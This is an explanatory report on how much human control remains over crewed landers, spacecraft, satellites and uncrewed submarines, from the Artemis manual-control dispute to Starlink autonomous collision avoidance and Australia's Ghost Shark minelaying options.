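Two companies are building landers for Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. SpaceX is adapting Starship, and Blue Origin is building a smaller lander called Blue Moon. The Inspector General's report IG-26-004 covers both companies' contracts.

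According to The Space Review, the auditors interpret the manual control requirement as applying "during all phases of flight". ArcaMax quotes them as finding that NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the company is "meeting the intent" of it. This suggests that SpaceX may believe its design already gives the crew enough control, rather than simply rejecting the requirement.

NASA's standard gives the technical reasoning for manual control, and the auditors add that it is "part of an essential crew survival strategy". The landing area makes such a strategy important. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* reports that slopes near the lunar south pole reach 20 degrees, while NASA requires the lander to tolerate a tilt of only 8 degrees. Starship is 171 feet (52 metres) tall and could tip over after landing, and NASA would have no way to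 rescue a stranded crew.

SpaceX's position is harder to establish because, according to VPK.name's *Отсутствие ручного управления у Starship создаст угрозу американским астронавтам на Луне*, the auditors did not describe the disagreement in detail. Lega Nerd's *La NASA e SpaceX litigano sui controlli manuali di Starship* (2026) describes the company as wanting to rely almost entirely on autonomous guidance.

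There is a reasonable engineering case for landing Starship without manual control. Its cabin is more than 115 feet above the ground, so a pilot would probably need cameras and other sensors to see where the legs would land. If those sensors failed, the pilot might have as little information as the computer. NASA's considerations for deciding what a crew should control include reaction time and whether a person can perform the function at all.

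SpaceX can also point to the precision of its automatic landings. On 14 November 2026, a Starship returned from orbit and descended to its launch tower, where two mechanical arms caught it (Greenwood, 2026, *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*). The company had already caught three of the boosters that launch Starship.

But a launch tower stands in a known place, with level ground around it. On the Moon, the lander may have to recognise an unmapped boulder or steep slope. The two kinds of landing also differ in the options available after a failure. When the booster's engines stopped too soon on the November flight, its guidance system detected that it was out of position for a catch and automatically diverted it towards the Gulf of Mexico. That was sensible for an empty booster, but a lander with people on board would have to climb back to orbit or find another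 place to land.

SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) quotes the auditors' finding that NASA's own record of the risk concerning Starship's manual control showed "a worsening trend". The auditors were concerned that without an agreement by the critical design review, at which engineers settle a design in detail before building it, SpaceX might "lock in automation as the only available landing method" or have to make expensive late changes. They thought this made SpaceX more likely to ask NASA to waive the requirement.

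Blue Origin had not yet made key decisions about manual control, although its design review was close. According to New Space Economy, the auditors expected that review in about July 2026 and SpaceX's in August. NASA staff were helping the companies design manual control, choose landing sites and detect hazards.

NASA had already granted SpaceX a waiver on manual control for Crew Dragon, the capsule that takes astronauts to the International Space Station. By then SpaceX had flown a cargo version of Dragon for years. The Inspector General pointed out that Starship will not have a comparable flight record in the conditions of a lunar landing, and recommended that NASA review the Dragon waiver for lessons. NASA agreed, but this did not commit it to refusing a waiver for Starship.

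### What the Apollo commanders did

The auditors supported their argument with the six Apollo landings. The Space Review reports that the crew had to use backup manual controls in all six. Apollo commanders could change where they landed in two ways, only one of which was flying by hand.

During the approach, the lunar module's computer steered it towards a target site and displayed an angle. The commander found that angle on a scale marked on his window and looked through it to see where the computer was taking him. If he didn't like the site, he could nudge his hand controller to move the target in small steps, and the computer calculated a new path.

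Nearer the ground, the commander could change to a mode in which he tilted the module with the hand controller and set the rate of descent with a switch. The computer still fired the thrusters and adjusted the engine to hold the rate he set, but it no longer chose the path. All six commanders used this mode to land, and it appears to meet the minimum in NASA's current standard.

Neil Armstrong had the strongest reason to take over. According to VPK.name, the computer was steering Apollo 11 into an area of boulders, where the module might have tipped over. Earlier in the approach, when moving the target would have been easier, alarms from the overloaded computer had drawn the crew's attention inside the cabin. Armstrong flew past the boulders by hand and landed with less than a minute of fuel left.

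A late change of site uses much more fuel than an early one because the lander has to hold itself up while it moves. The Moon's gravity $g$ is about 1.62 metres per second squared, so a lander that hovers for a time $t$ uses roughly this much of its remaining ability to change speed:

$$\Delta v \approx g\,t$$

Suppose a lander is almost at the ground and has to move 100 metres sideways. Tilting by 10 degrees to speed up, then the other way to stop, takes about 37 seconds and uses about 60 metres a second of delta-v. If the crew choose the new site 100 seconds before landing, the lander can drift across at 1 metre a second while it descends. Starting and stopping that drift uses about 2 metres a second, a thirtieth as much.

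A crew that can see a landing hazard from a distance does better to choose a new site and let the automation fly there. The crew needs to fly by hand when a hazard becomes visible too late for that, or when the guidance has gone wrong. Pete Conrad used both methods on Apollo 12. He moved the target several times during the approach, then flew the last part by hand and landed about 160 metres from the Surveyor 3 probe, which he had come to inspect.

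On all six Apollo landings, the commander took over before the automatic landing program finished, so nobody knows how often it would have landed safely. The program could not detect boulders. A modern lander with sensors that recognise hazards could avoid some of the places that Armstrong had to avoid by eye. Apollo 11 is therefore good evidence that a person or a system has to check the landing site during the descent, but weaker evidence that a pilot has to steer.

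Apollo 14 offers better evidence for overriding automation. Before the descent, a faulty switch began sending the computer a false abort signal. If the signal had returned after the landing engine started, the computer would have abandoned the landing. Engineers on Earth devised commands that made the computer ignore the switch, and the crew typed them in.

The crew could block a false abort, as NASA's override clause now requires, but doing so also disabled the abort switch. In an emergency, they would have had to start a real abort through the computer's keyboard, which takes longer. An override can therefore protect against one failure while making another harder to deal with. No Apollo crew ever aborted a landing attempt, so the programme does not show how well a crew would judge when to abort.

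### Docking with a space station

Crew Dragon normally docks with the space station by itself. On its first flight with astronauts, in May 2020, Doug Hurley briefly flew the capsule by touchscreen during the approach to test the manual controls, then returned it to automatic control for the docking. According to Lega Nerd, SpaceX had wanted to rely only on touchscreens and NASA had asked for a more direct way to fly, so they compromised by putting manual controls on the screens. Dragon's crew could therefore still fly by hand under the waiver.

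Dragon's record shows that an automatic system can do a delicate job reliably while the crew supervise. But docking is more forgiving than landing. A capsule near the station can stop or back away, and there may be many minutes for someone to understand a problem. Waiting uses little propellant because both craft are in orbit and the capsule does not have to hold itself up against gravity, whereas a lander above the Moon uses fuel every second it waits.

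When an uncrewed spacecraft approaches a crewed one, NASA requires at least that the crew be able to command it to hold, continue or break away. None of these commands involves flying by hand. They are enough if backing away is nearly always safe, and Dragon's dockings give some support for relying on them during docking. During a lunar landing, breaking away means firing an engine to return to orbit, which has its own risks.

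The cargo flights that preceded Crew Dragon were also more relevant to its job than Starship's flights have been to a lunar landing. The first version of cargo Dragon repeatedly flew the approach to the station and the return to Earth, although astronauts caught it with the station's robotic arm because it did not dock by itself.

Boeing's Starliner is the best recent case for hand flying. On 6 June 2024, as it approached the International Space Station with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on board, five of its thrusters failed and it lost some control of its movement. Wilmore flew it by hand and kept it steady near the station while controllers worked on the problem. He then had to let go of the controls so they could reset the thrusters. Four of the five recovered, and Starliner docked automatically.

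Hand flying only gave the ground team time, and the team then fixed the problem by commanding the spacecraft remotely. NASA requires this remote capability in a separate clause, for cases where it would prevent a catastrophe. Wilmore was also using the same thrusters as the automation, so even the independent flight control system that NASA prefers would not have helped if too few thrusters had worked.

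VPK.name reports that the auditors cited Starliner when arguing for manual control, and that they believed its problems could have led to the loss of the crew. Wilmore did control the spacecraft, though with diminishing means, so the report's description of the crew as having no effective means of control is too strong.

An abort was not clearly the safe choice either. Flying away from the station would have removed the risk of collision, but Wilmore later said he was not sure Starliner could return to Earth in that condition. A crew can abort only if the equipment needed for the abort still works.

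A lunar crew could expect less help from the ground. A message to the Moon and its reply take about 2.6 seconds, which matters little if controllers have half an hour to reset thrusters. In the last minute of a landing, a team on Earth would have too little time to diagnose a fault even without the delay, and the delay would shorten it further. The crew might still keep the lander steady by hand, as Wilmore did, but they would have to land or abort before anyone could restore the failed system.

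### What a waiver would have to rest on

Changes to the Artemis schedule have given NASA and SpaceX more time. In late February 2026, shortly before the Inspector General's report appeared, NASA changed Artemis III from a lunar landing to a test flight in Earth orbit, planned for 2027. The first landing is now due in 2028. The disagreement was still unresolved in May, when NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon* described it again.

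When NASA announced revised contracts in October 2026, it did not mention manual control. NASA no longer assigns either company a particular landing and will choose the first lander according to which is ready. SpaceX has agreed to demonstrate its crew cabin twice. Blue Origin will add what NASA calls human-in-the-loop tests, to help develop training and operations. The term here means tests in which people take part, so readers cannot tell from it whether Blue Moon's crew will be able to fly by hand.

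NASA requires both companies to land without a crew before they carry astronauts. One success would show that the automation can land the spacecraft, but it would be weak evidence of reliability. NASA's limit for the risk of losing a crew during lunar operations is 1 in 40. If landing were the only risk, a company would need about 120 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that it met that limit. New Space Economy reports that Starship meets the limit on current estimates, but the auditors warned that early estimates for Apollo and the Space Shuttle had been too optimistic.

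The test lander will also differ from the one that carries people. SpacePolicyOnline reports that NASA does not require it to have life support, airlocks or Starship's elevator, so it will have a different weight, which affects how it responds to its engines and thrusters. The test also cannot show how well a crew would fly the lander by hand, because nobody will be on board. SpaceX would have to show that in simulators, with pilots who face the faults and poor views that would make them take over. Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX left out the false warnings that accompanied a faulty sensor, and simulator tests of a lunar landing could leave out similar complications.

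As with airline crews, manual control reduces risk only if crews prevent more crashes than they cause. Suppose, for illustration, that the automation fails in one landing in 100 and that a crew flying by hand would save half of those flights. Manual control then reduces risk if crews crash fewer than one in 200 of the landings that would otherwise have succeeded. If better automation fails only once in 1,000 landings, that limit falls to one in 2,000. SpaceX's case for a waiver therefore becomes stronger as it gathers evidence that its automation is reliable, but it has to make most of that case before Starship has landed on the Moon more than once or twice.

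NASA could also waive the requirement for only the last seconds before touchdown, when a pilot may have no time to take over safely and a handover could itself cause a crash. SpaceX could justify this waiver more easily than one for the whole descent, because higher up the crew would have time to notice that the guidance was heading for the wrong place. Choosing a new target would not help if the guidance itself was at fault, and aborting would give up a landing that the crew might have completed by hand.

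## Satellites and planetary probes that cannot wait for Earth

The crew of a lunar lander can at least try to take over from a failed computer. Most spacecraft carry no crew, so their supervisors are on Earth and must intervene by radio. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* (2025), a study of how engineers can build trust in autonomous machines, puts the delay at one or two seconds in low Earth orbit, several seconds each way at the Moon, and up to 22 minutes each way at Mars. A radio signal takes only about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so relays and processing presumably account for the rest of that delay.

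Gaps in contact can matter more than the signal delay. A satellite in low orbit passes over any one ground station for only about ten minutes at a time. Mars missions can go up to 21 days without contact, and controllers normally send a rover new commands only once every one to three days. A lander proposed for Jupiter's moon Europa would have a 45-minute delay each way and be out of contact for 42 hours at a time.

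When Mars is farthest from Earth, a spacecraft's warning and the command sent in reply take a total of 44 minutes to travel between the planets. If a fault can destroy the craft sooner than that, controllers cannot help, however alert they are. The craft must handle such faults itself and survive slower ones until controllers can respond.

### Reaction time as a design requirement

A European standard, ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), covers both needs. ECSS is a joint effort by the European Space Agency (ESA), national space agencies and industry. The standard applies to uncrewed craft and replaces a version from 2008. Four of its clauses define what the craft and its supervisors owe each other:

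- *Normal work.* The craft must continue routine operations without contact for a set number of days.
- *Survival.* After a failure that it cannot repair, the craft must survive for a set number of days without contact.
- *Reaction time.* Ground staff must never have to react in less than a set number of hours. Critical phases of the mission have their own figure.
- *Override.* Ground staff must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off individually.

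Each mission sets its own values. For deep-space missions, ECSS recommends a survival time of at least ten days plus the longest solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between the craft and Earth and disrupts radio contact. A craft facing a 21-day conjunction should therefore be able to survive alone for at least 31 days.

Under the reaction-time clause, a spacecraft must handle by itself any fault that would do serious harm before people on the ground could respond. Suppose a mission sets the reaction time at 12 hours, to allow for a missed radio pass, a night without the right engineer on duty and a meeting to decide what to do. If a stuck heater would drain the battery in five hours, the designers have to add an onboard function that switches it off. They can leave a fault to the ground staff if it would take three days to damage an instrument.

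Under the ECSS clause, a mission first decides how long its operators may take to respond, and the designers then have to build a craft that tolerates that delay. Engineers can test the result by simulating each fault, sending no commands for 12 hours and checking whether the craft survives. Boeing did the reverse on the 737 MAX, whose safety depended on pilots reacting quickly.

The clause's strictness depends on the time limit each mission chooses. A team could choose half an hour and still comply while relying on controllers to monitor the craft constantly. During a landing that takes minutes, a limit of an hour or more means the craft must handle every fault itself.

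### Waiting for help in safe mode

A craft usually survives a serious fault by entering safe mode. It typically switches off its instruments, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions. ECSS requires safe mode to keep the craft safe for much longer than ground controllers need to react, and to keep a radio link open throughout.

Safe mode, which stops the mission, should be a late resort. Onboard software first tries to fix a failure at the lowest possible level, for example by repeating a command or switching to a spare unit. It passes anything it cannot handle up to the next level, and the highest level is the ground staff. The software should trigger safe mode only if the failure affects a function critical to the whole system, and the craft then stays in safe mode until people tell it to leave.

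NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it flew past Pluto. Its main computer had become overloaded while compressing images and storing the commands for the flyby, so the probe switched to its backup computer and alerted Earth. Although signals took about four and a half hours each way, the team restored normal operations in three days because the probe could stay in safe mode until commands arrived.

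If New Horizons had waited for help from Earth a week later, it would have missed its only chance to observe Pluto up close. The team had therefore planned for the probe to attempt its own repairs during the flyby and keep observing. Under the ECSS standard, by contrast, no normal operation, even a critical one, should require disabling safe mode. A craft falling through an atmosphere has no safe condition to retreat to, so a lander's designers would have to adapt that clause, as the standard allows.

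The override clause also has limits in practice. Controllers can disable any fault response except passive hardware such as a fuse, and in normal modes a disabled response stays off until they switch it back on. Safe mode itself has a safeguard against being disabled by mistake, such as a requirement for two separate commands. But controllers have to disable a response before it starts. From 20 light-minutes away, they can switch off an unreliable monitor the day before a manoeuvre, but they cannot veto its actions as they happen. Disabling a function can also remove protection that the craft needs later, as the Apollo 14 crew found when they blocked a false abort signal.

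### What the autonomy levels measure

ECSS also defines four levels of autonomy for a spacecraft's normal operations. The examples in the table are not part of the standard.

| Level | How the craft operates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Controllers command it in real time, with limited onboard functions for safety | A satellite that works mainly while in contact |
| E2 | It carries out a schedule that people planned and loaded beforehand | A rover that drives a fixed series of distances and turns |
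| E3 | It adapts its operations to events | A Mars lander that opens its parachute when its measurements meet set conditions |
| E4 | It replans to reach a goal | A satellite that plans its own manoeuvres to avoid collisions |

Like the word "autonomous", these levels do not show whether anyone can stop the craft. A simple E2 craft behind the Sun follows a schedule that nobody can interrupt, while a supervisor may have a full override for an E4 satellite in constant contact. NASA's Starling, a group of four small satellites in low orbit, fits E3 because its software lets the satellites act on predefined commands without waiting for Earth (NASA, 2025).

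### Landing on Mars

NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars on 18 February 2021. The descent through the atmosphere took about seven minutes, but a signal took about 11 minutes to reach Earth, so no one could intervene during the landing. When controllers learned that the descent had begun, the rover had already been on the ground for about four minutes.

People had still made many of the decisions. Months before the landing, engineers had marked dangerous ground on a map made from orbit. During the descent, the landing system compared camera images with this map to work out where the craft was, then steered towards a safe spot within reach. When Neil Armstrong landed on the Moon, he had to judge the terrain and work out his position during the descent.

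ESA's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 because its landing sequence acted on a false altitude. When the parachute opened, the lander swung so fast that a rotation sensor stayed at its maximum reading for about a second, longer than the designers expected. The software treated the reading as accurate and calculated that the lander had tipped about 165 degrees, almost upside down.

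A radar was correctly measuring the distance to the ground. To turn that distance $r$ into an altitude $h$, the software corrected for the angle $\theta$ at which it thought the radar was pointing away from straight down:

$$h = r\cos\theta$$

The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so the software converted a distance of 3.7 kilometres into an altitude of roughly minus 3.6 kilometres. Because this put the lander below the surface, the software released the parachute, fired the braking thrusters for about three seconds instead of about 30, and switched on the equipment meant for use after landing. Schiaparelli fell to the ground from about 3.7 kilometres up.

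Anyone who saw a negative altitude would have known something was wrong, but a signal took nearly ten minutes to reach Earth and the fall lasted about half a minute. Even without the delay, a controller would have had little time to find the fault and restart the thrusters. People could act only afterwards, when ESA's investigators used data the lander had transmitted during its descent to reconstruct the error and recommend better checks for later landers.

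One current ECSS clause forbids fault protection from reacting to a single reading, but Schiaparelli's sensor gave the same wrong value for a whole second. Another clause addresses this kind of error better by requiring failure detection to be independent of normal control, for example by using different sensors. A separate check that rejected any altitude below ground, or any landing seconds after the parachute opened, could have prevented the early release. Engineers have to write such checks before the flight, as they do with a rocket's destruct rules.

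### DART's last four hours

NASA's DART spacecraft hit the small asteroid Dimorphos on 26 September 2022 to test whether an impact could change its orbit. About four hours before impact, when the spacecraft was roughly 90,000 kilometres from the asteroid, controllers handed the steering over to onboard software. Radio signals took only 38 seconds each way, so distance alone did not rule out control from Earth.

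DART needed automatic steering to hit Dimorphos. The asteroid is about 160 metres wide, and DART's camera could not distinguish it from the larger asteroid it orbits until about an hour before impact. With an hour left, a sideways velocity error of just over 2 centimetres a second (80 metres ÷ 3,600 seconds) was enough to turn a hit on the centre into a miss. The software could correct the course from one image to the next. Controllers would have had to receive an image, measure the error, and calculate, check and send a correction, then repeat the process as the view improved.

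The early handover gave controllers time to see whether the software was following the right object, and for most of the four hours a command from Earth could still have arrived in time. Controllers were therefore on the loop for problems that developed slowly. Any command based on an image taken in the last 76 seconds would have arrived after the impact. By then there was little left to override, because DART had stopped correcting its course about two and a half minutes before it hit.

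### Who plans a rover's drive

A rover is easier to supervise than a lander because it can stop when its software is uncertain. Its human drivers usually plot waypoints up to 100 metres apart and send them to Mars. Perseverance's navigation system, AutoNav, then steers around obstacles between the waypoints. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* reports that the rover used AutoNav for 88% of its driving in its first year.

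In December 2025 an AI system plotted the waypoints for two drives by the Perseverance rover on Mars, of 210 and 246 metres. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the model, Anthropic's Claude, worked from orbital images and slope data. JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover, says the model plotted the waypoints "without the input of human route planners". Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them.

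According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the drivers also changed the plan. Ground-level images that the model had not seen showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers adjusted the route there. Anthropic describes the changes as minor. It had an interest in a good result, but its account gives people a larger role than JPL's does.

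People were in the loop for the plan, because they checked everything before it went to Mars. The drives did not raise the rover's own level of autonomy, since the AI ran on Earth and Perseverance received waypoints as it would from human drivers. According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers expect the method to halve planning time, but two drives are too few to show whether reviewers who had come to trust the AI would miss its mistakes.

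Nobody could intervene in time during the drive. The second drive lasted two and a half hours, at an average speed of about 1.6 metres a minute. With a signal delay of 20 minutes each way, the rover would have gone about another 65 metres between photographing a hazard and receiving an order to stop. Reviewing the plan was the last chance to prevent an accident like the one in 2009, when the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap and never got out.

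### How Starlink satellites avoid collisions

Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, had more than 10,000 satellites in low orbit by June 2026. Operators could contact them within seconds, but the satellites plan and carry out their own manoeuvres to avoid collisions. For these satellites, the number of decisions limits human control more than the communication delay does.

*Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a paper by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues from NASA, SpaceX and a software supplier, describes how the system worked in 2023. Every eight hours, a US Space Force squadron compared the satellites' expected paths with its catalogue of objects in orbit. SpaceX sent the satellites the results, which included objects far enough away to matter only if a satellite changed course.

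About every ten minutes, each satellite recalculated its path for the next 48 hours and checked it against those objects. If the risk was too high, it tried other paths until it found a safe one, then sent the new plan to the ground at the next opportunity. Routine adjustments could not change the next 12 hours of the plan; only the collision-avoidance software could.

A Starlink satellite now moves if the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, whereas the industry standard is 1 in 10,000, according to SpaceX (2026) in a report to the US communications regulator. Nearly all the manoeuvres are therefore unnecessary in hindsight. Auto GCAS waits until the last moment because a needless pull-up disturbs the pilot, but an early course change costs a satellite very little. A small change of speed $\Delta v$ along the orbit shifts the satellite's position over several orbits by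 about:

$$d \approx 3\,\Delta v\,t$$

Changing the satellite's speed by 1 centimetre per second 12 hours ahead moves it about 1.3 kilometres. With three hours left, moving it as far would take four times the change in speed.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, SpaceX counted 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres, or one every 76 seconds. If a person spent ten minutes approving each one, SpaceX would need about 24 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Almost all the requests would concern collisions that would never have happened, so reviewing them would be poor preparation for spotting a mistake.

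The total was up from 148,696 in the previous six months, but the increase does not simply reflect growing danger. The network has also grown, and de Selding noted in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX had lowered its threshold for maneuvering before an earlier rise.

Small risks add up over many manoeuvres. In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026), the astronautics professor Hugh Lewis estimates that each manoeuvre leaves about a one-in-a-million chance of collision. He expects the Starlink network to have made a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one collision by then would be about 63%, or about 10% if the remaining risk were ten times smaller. Both results depend on uncertain collision estimates. Tommaso Sgobba, who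 directs an international space safety association, told Pultarova that changing air drag makes the estimates so inaccurate that satellites often dodge "ghosts".

According to a SpaceX filing quoted by the fan site Tesmanian, staff who oversee the satellites are always on call and can order one to hold its course if another operator prefers to move. Hejduk and colleagues found that a satellite on station typically manoeuvred within about five hours of finalising its plan. Staff could therefore often intervene in a particular case, but they could hardly examine all of the 1,100 or so manoeuvres a day. For most of these, people are only nominally on the loop unless another operator calls.

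Starlink's *Satellite Operators* page gives other operators the satellites' predicted paths for the next 72 hours, updated three times a day, and a telephone line staffed around the clock. The predictions can be hours old, so they may not include a change that a satellite has just made to its planned path. SpaceX also runs a free screening service, described in Starlink's *Space Safety Platform Documentation*, which updates satellite positions hourly and usually checks a submitted path in under a minute.

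### When both satellites can move

Automatic avoidance works best when the other object cannot manoeuvre. If two satellites are due at the same crossing point at the same moment and each delays its arrival by 0.2 seconds, they will still collide, even though both manoeuvres went as planned. Hejduk and colleagues warn that satellites from two automated networks could steer into each other in this way if neither network can obtain the other's plans in time.

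TCAS units on aircraft coordinate with each other to prevent this mistake, but satellites have no common equivalent. In 2019 ESA moved its Aeolus satellite out of the path of a Starlink satellite. An ESA official quoted in The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night* said that without traffic rules, avoidance relied on the operators' "pragmatism". Dickey (2023) compares orbit with the high seas, where no state controls traffic either, but ships have international rules on avoiding collisions.

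Operators have filled part of the gap with private agreements. SpaceX has agreed to make all the necessary manoeuvres when its satellites approach NASA's. In return, NASA announces its own manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and keeps to the plan. When other operators' satellites pass through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX usually lets them act first but keeps the right to manoeuvre closer to the time of the encounter if the risk remains.

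A single operator cannot take on every manoeuvre if several large automated networks share an orbit. NASA and SpaceX therefore designed a service that screens planned paths within minutes and lets each operator claim or refuse responsibility for a close approach. The designers considered a central authority to assign responsibility, but doubted that operators from different countries would obey it. Regulators could check the service's records afterwards to see whether anyone had acted.

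NASA reports that Starling tested this arrangement with Starlink. Starling accepted responsibility for a close approach, then planned and carried out a manoeuvre without human help. The test plan gave human monitors kill switches and kept serious collision risks out of the automated process, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the arrangement would perform in a dangerous encounter.

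Coordination also works only between operators who take part. According to SpaceX's latest report, the ten objects that Starlink satellites dodged most often were all other operators' satellites, not debris. SpaceX says that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither predicted paths nor contact details. The problem is wider than those two countries, according to AMOS's *2025 Key Findings International SSA STM Operator Exchange* (2026). One operator found 1,600 spacecraft in its part of orbit and had no contact details for about half of them. It emailed the roughly 60 operators it could identify about coordinating manoeuvres, and eight replied.

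## Submarines and combat aircraft out of contact with their operators

Radio signals fade within metres in seawater, so an uncrewed submarine can lose contact with its supervisor a few kilometres from the ship that launched it. Combat aircraft usually have a radio link, but an enemy may jam it. Operators of both have to decide beforehand what the vehicle may do alone, including what it may attack if it is armed.

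### Why radio fails under water

Seawater conducts electricity, so a radio wave sets up currents in the water and loses its energy to them. Over a distance called the skin depth, the wave weakens to about 37% of its strength. In typical seawater, a wave with a frequency of $f$ hertz has a skin depth in metres of roughly:

$$\delta \approx \frac{250}{\sqrt{f}}$$

Radio signals fade quickly in seawater. The skin depth, over which a signal falls to about 37% of its strength, is 25 centimetres at 1 megahertz and 1.8 metres at 20 kilohertz. Navies broadcast to submarines at around 20 kilohertz, but at 18 metres, or ten skin depths, the signal has less than a 20,000th of its original strength. These broadcasts are also slow, and submarines cannot reply the same way because the transmitters need huge antennas. Satellite navigation signals do not reach a submerged vehicle.

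Sound travels much farther through seawater than radio waves do, so underwater vehicles use acoustic modems, which turn data into sound. But sound moves at about 1,500 metres a second in seawater, about 200,000 times slower than radio waves in air. A message takes about as long to cross 2 kilometres of water as a radio signal takes to reach the Moon. Water also absorbs high-pitched sound, so long-range links must use low frequencies, which carry little data. Echoes from the surface and seabed blur the signal.

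Engineers have a rule of thumb from about 2000 that a modem's range in kilometres multiplied by its data rate in kilobits per second rarely exceeds 40. The table applies this rule to three distances. Some newer modems do better at short range, and many links in rough or shallow water do much worse.

| Range | One-way delay | Data rate | Time to send a 100-kilobyte sonar image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.7 seconds | 40 kbit/s | 20 seconds |
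| 10 km | 7 seconds | 4 kbit/s | More than 3 minutes |
| 100 km | 67 seconds | 0.4 kbit/s | 33 minutes |

A vehicle moving at 1.5 metres a second that detects a rock 50 metres ahead will reach it in 33 seconds. A supervisor 10 kilometres away could not receive the sonar image in that time, so the vehicle has to steer around the rock by itself. The supervisor could, however, monitor a slowly draining battery through short status messages and order the vehicle to surface. People can therefore be on the loop for slow problems while a support ship stays within acoustic range.

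Often no ship stays near an autonomous submarine to communicate with it by sound. Keeping one nearby is expensive, and a military vehicle that transmits sound may reveal its position. Humans are then out of the loop for every function until the vehicle comes up.

### What operators decide before a dive

Before launch, operators load a mission plan that typically covers:

- *Route.* Waypoints, speed, and either a depth or a height above the seabed.
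- *Limits.* The greatest depth, the smallest safe distance from the seabed and the edge of the permitted area.
- *Surfacing.* When the vehicle should come up to fix its position by satellite and exchange messages.
- *Aborts.* The conditions for giving up, such as a leak, a low battery or a dive below the depth limit.

When they abort a mission, many underwater vehicles drop a weight and float to the surface. An electromagnet often holds the weight, so it also drops if the vehicle loses power.

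The surfacing rule determines how soon a supervisor learns of a problem. If a vehicle surfaces every 24 hours and something goes wrong at a random moment, the supervisor learns of it 12 hours later on average. At 1.5 metres a second, the vehicle could travel another 65 kilometres in that time. Its estimate of its own position also drifts while it is submerged, and an error of 0.2% of the distance travelled would amount to about 260 metres after a day. Surfacing more often reduces both problems, but it interrupts the survey and exposes a military vehicle to detection.

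### Autosub under the ice

Britain's Autosub vehicles, built in Southampton for ocean research, have worked under Antarctic ice, where they cannot surface. A vehicle in trouble can normally save itself by dropping its weight and floating up, but under the ice it would be trapped against the underside and lost.

Autosub2 disappeared under the Fimbul Ice Shelf in February 2005. An inquiry could not establish the cause, but considered an abort or a loss of power most likely. Any data the vehicle recorded is still under the ice with it. When people cannot intervene during a mission, they have to learn from it afterwards, and without that data they could learn much less.

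Its successor, Autosub3, made six missions under the floating end of Pine Island Glacier in January 2009 and travelled about 510 kilometres beneath the ice. On one mission it struck the ice but returned. To prepare, the British team had asked specialists to judge how likely each fault in the vehicle's record was to cause its loss in open water, near a coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. The number of faults is a poor measure of risk unless location is considered, because a fault that would only force an early recovery in open water may cause the loss of the vehicle under an ice shelf.

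Analysts can turn such judgements into a risk for a planned mission. If the chance of loss is a constant $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of losing the vehicle over a distance $d$ is:

$$P(\text{loss}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda d}$$

At an illustrative risk of loss of one in 1,000 per kilometre, a vehicle that travels 60 kilometres under the ice and back has an 11% chance of being lost. Before the dive, its owner decides whether the data are worth that risk, which is a real human decision.

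The team can also reduce the risk by first running the vehicle in open water within acoustic range, since many faults appear soon after launch. People are on the loop during that run. The vehicle can hold its position until they order it to continue under the ice, after which they can only wait.

An autonomous submarine with a good record can still be lost. The Swedish vehicle Ran travelled more than 1,000 kilometres beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf in 2022 to map its underside, then vanished there in January 2024.

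### Ghost Shark and its mines

When a research vehicle disappears, its owners mainly lose money and data, but an armed submarine can kill people while nobody is in contact with it. Australia's Ghost Shark is an extra-large uncrewed submarine that the defence company Anduril developed with government scientists. According to Libertad Digital's *Australia arma sus drones submarinos Ghost Shark* (2026), Australia paid for three prototypes in 2022 and ordered several dozen vehicles in September 2025 under a contract worth A$1.7 billion.

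The first Ghost Shark delivery came in January 2026, and the vehicles have since joined an exercise with American and British forces off southern California, as Sözcü's *Mürettebatsız yeni silah 'hayalet köpekbalığı' sahaya iniyor* reports. Al Bayan's *حرب بلا وجوه.. الشبح القرش يدخل الخدمة ويغيّر قواعد الحرب البحرية* describes Ghost Shark as already in operational service and able to work for long periods without direct human intervention. The Australian navy has set up a specialist unit to run it, with a dedicated control centre and teams that deploy the vehicles.

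On 19 October 2026 Pat Conroy, Australia's defence industry minister, announced three payloads approved for Ghost Shark after closed trials. UA.News' *Australia approves mines and drones for Ghost Shark* lists up to 12 naval mines, Altius aerial drones, and equipment for special forces. According to Libertad Digital, the drones can carry up to 4 kilograms of explosive and fly between 160 and more than 440 kilometres, depending on the version.

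These weapons allow different human roles. Radio works in the air, so an operator could in principle approve or veto an Altius drone's attack after launch. People choose a mine's location before Ghost Shark sails, but the submarine may lay the mine while out of contact, and the mine then reacts to a passing ship without human approval.

Public accounts of the payloads give few details of when a person must approve their use. Planners could give a minelaying submarine any of these orders:

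| Order | If no message gets through | Human role in the laying |
|---|---|---|
| Lay the mines at a set time | It lays them | Out of the loop |
| Come near the surface to listen, then lay them unless recalled | It lays them | On the loop, if a recall can get through |
| Come near the surface to listen, then lay them only if told to | It keeps them | In the loop |

Suppose the submarine sails on Monday to lay mines on Friday, and the two sides agree on a ceasefire on Wednesday. Under the first order, the submarine lays the mines anyway. The third order prevents this even if the radio fails, but an enemy could stop the mission by jamming the signal. The second and third orders both require the submarine to raise an antenna close to where it most needs to hide.

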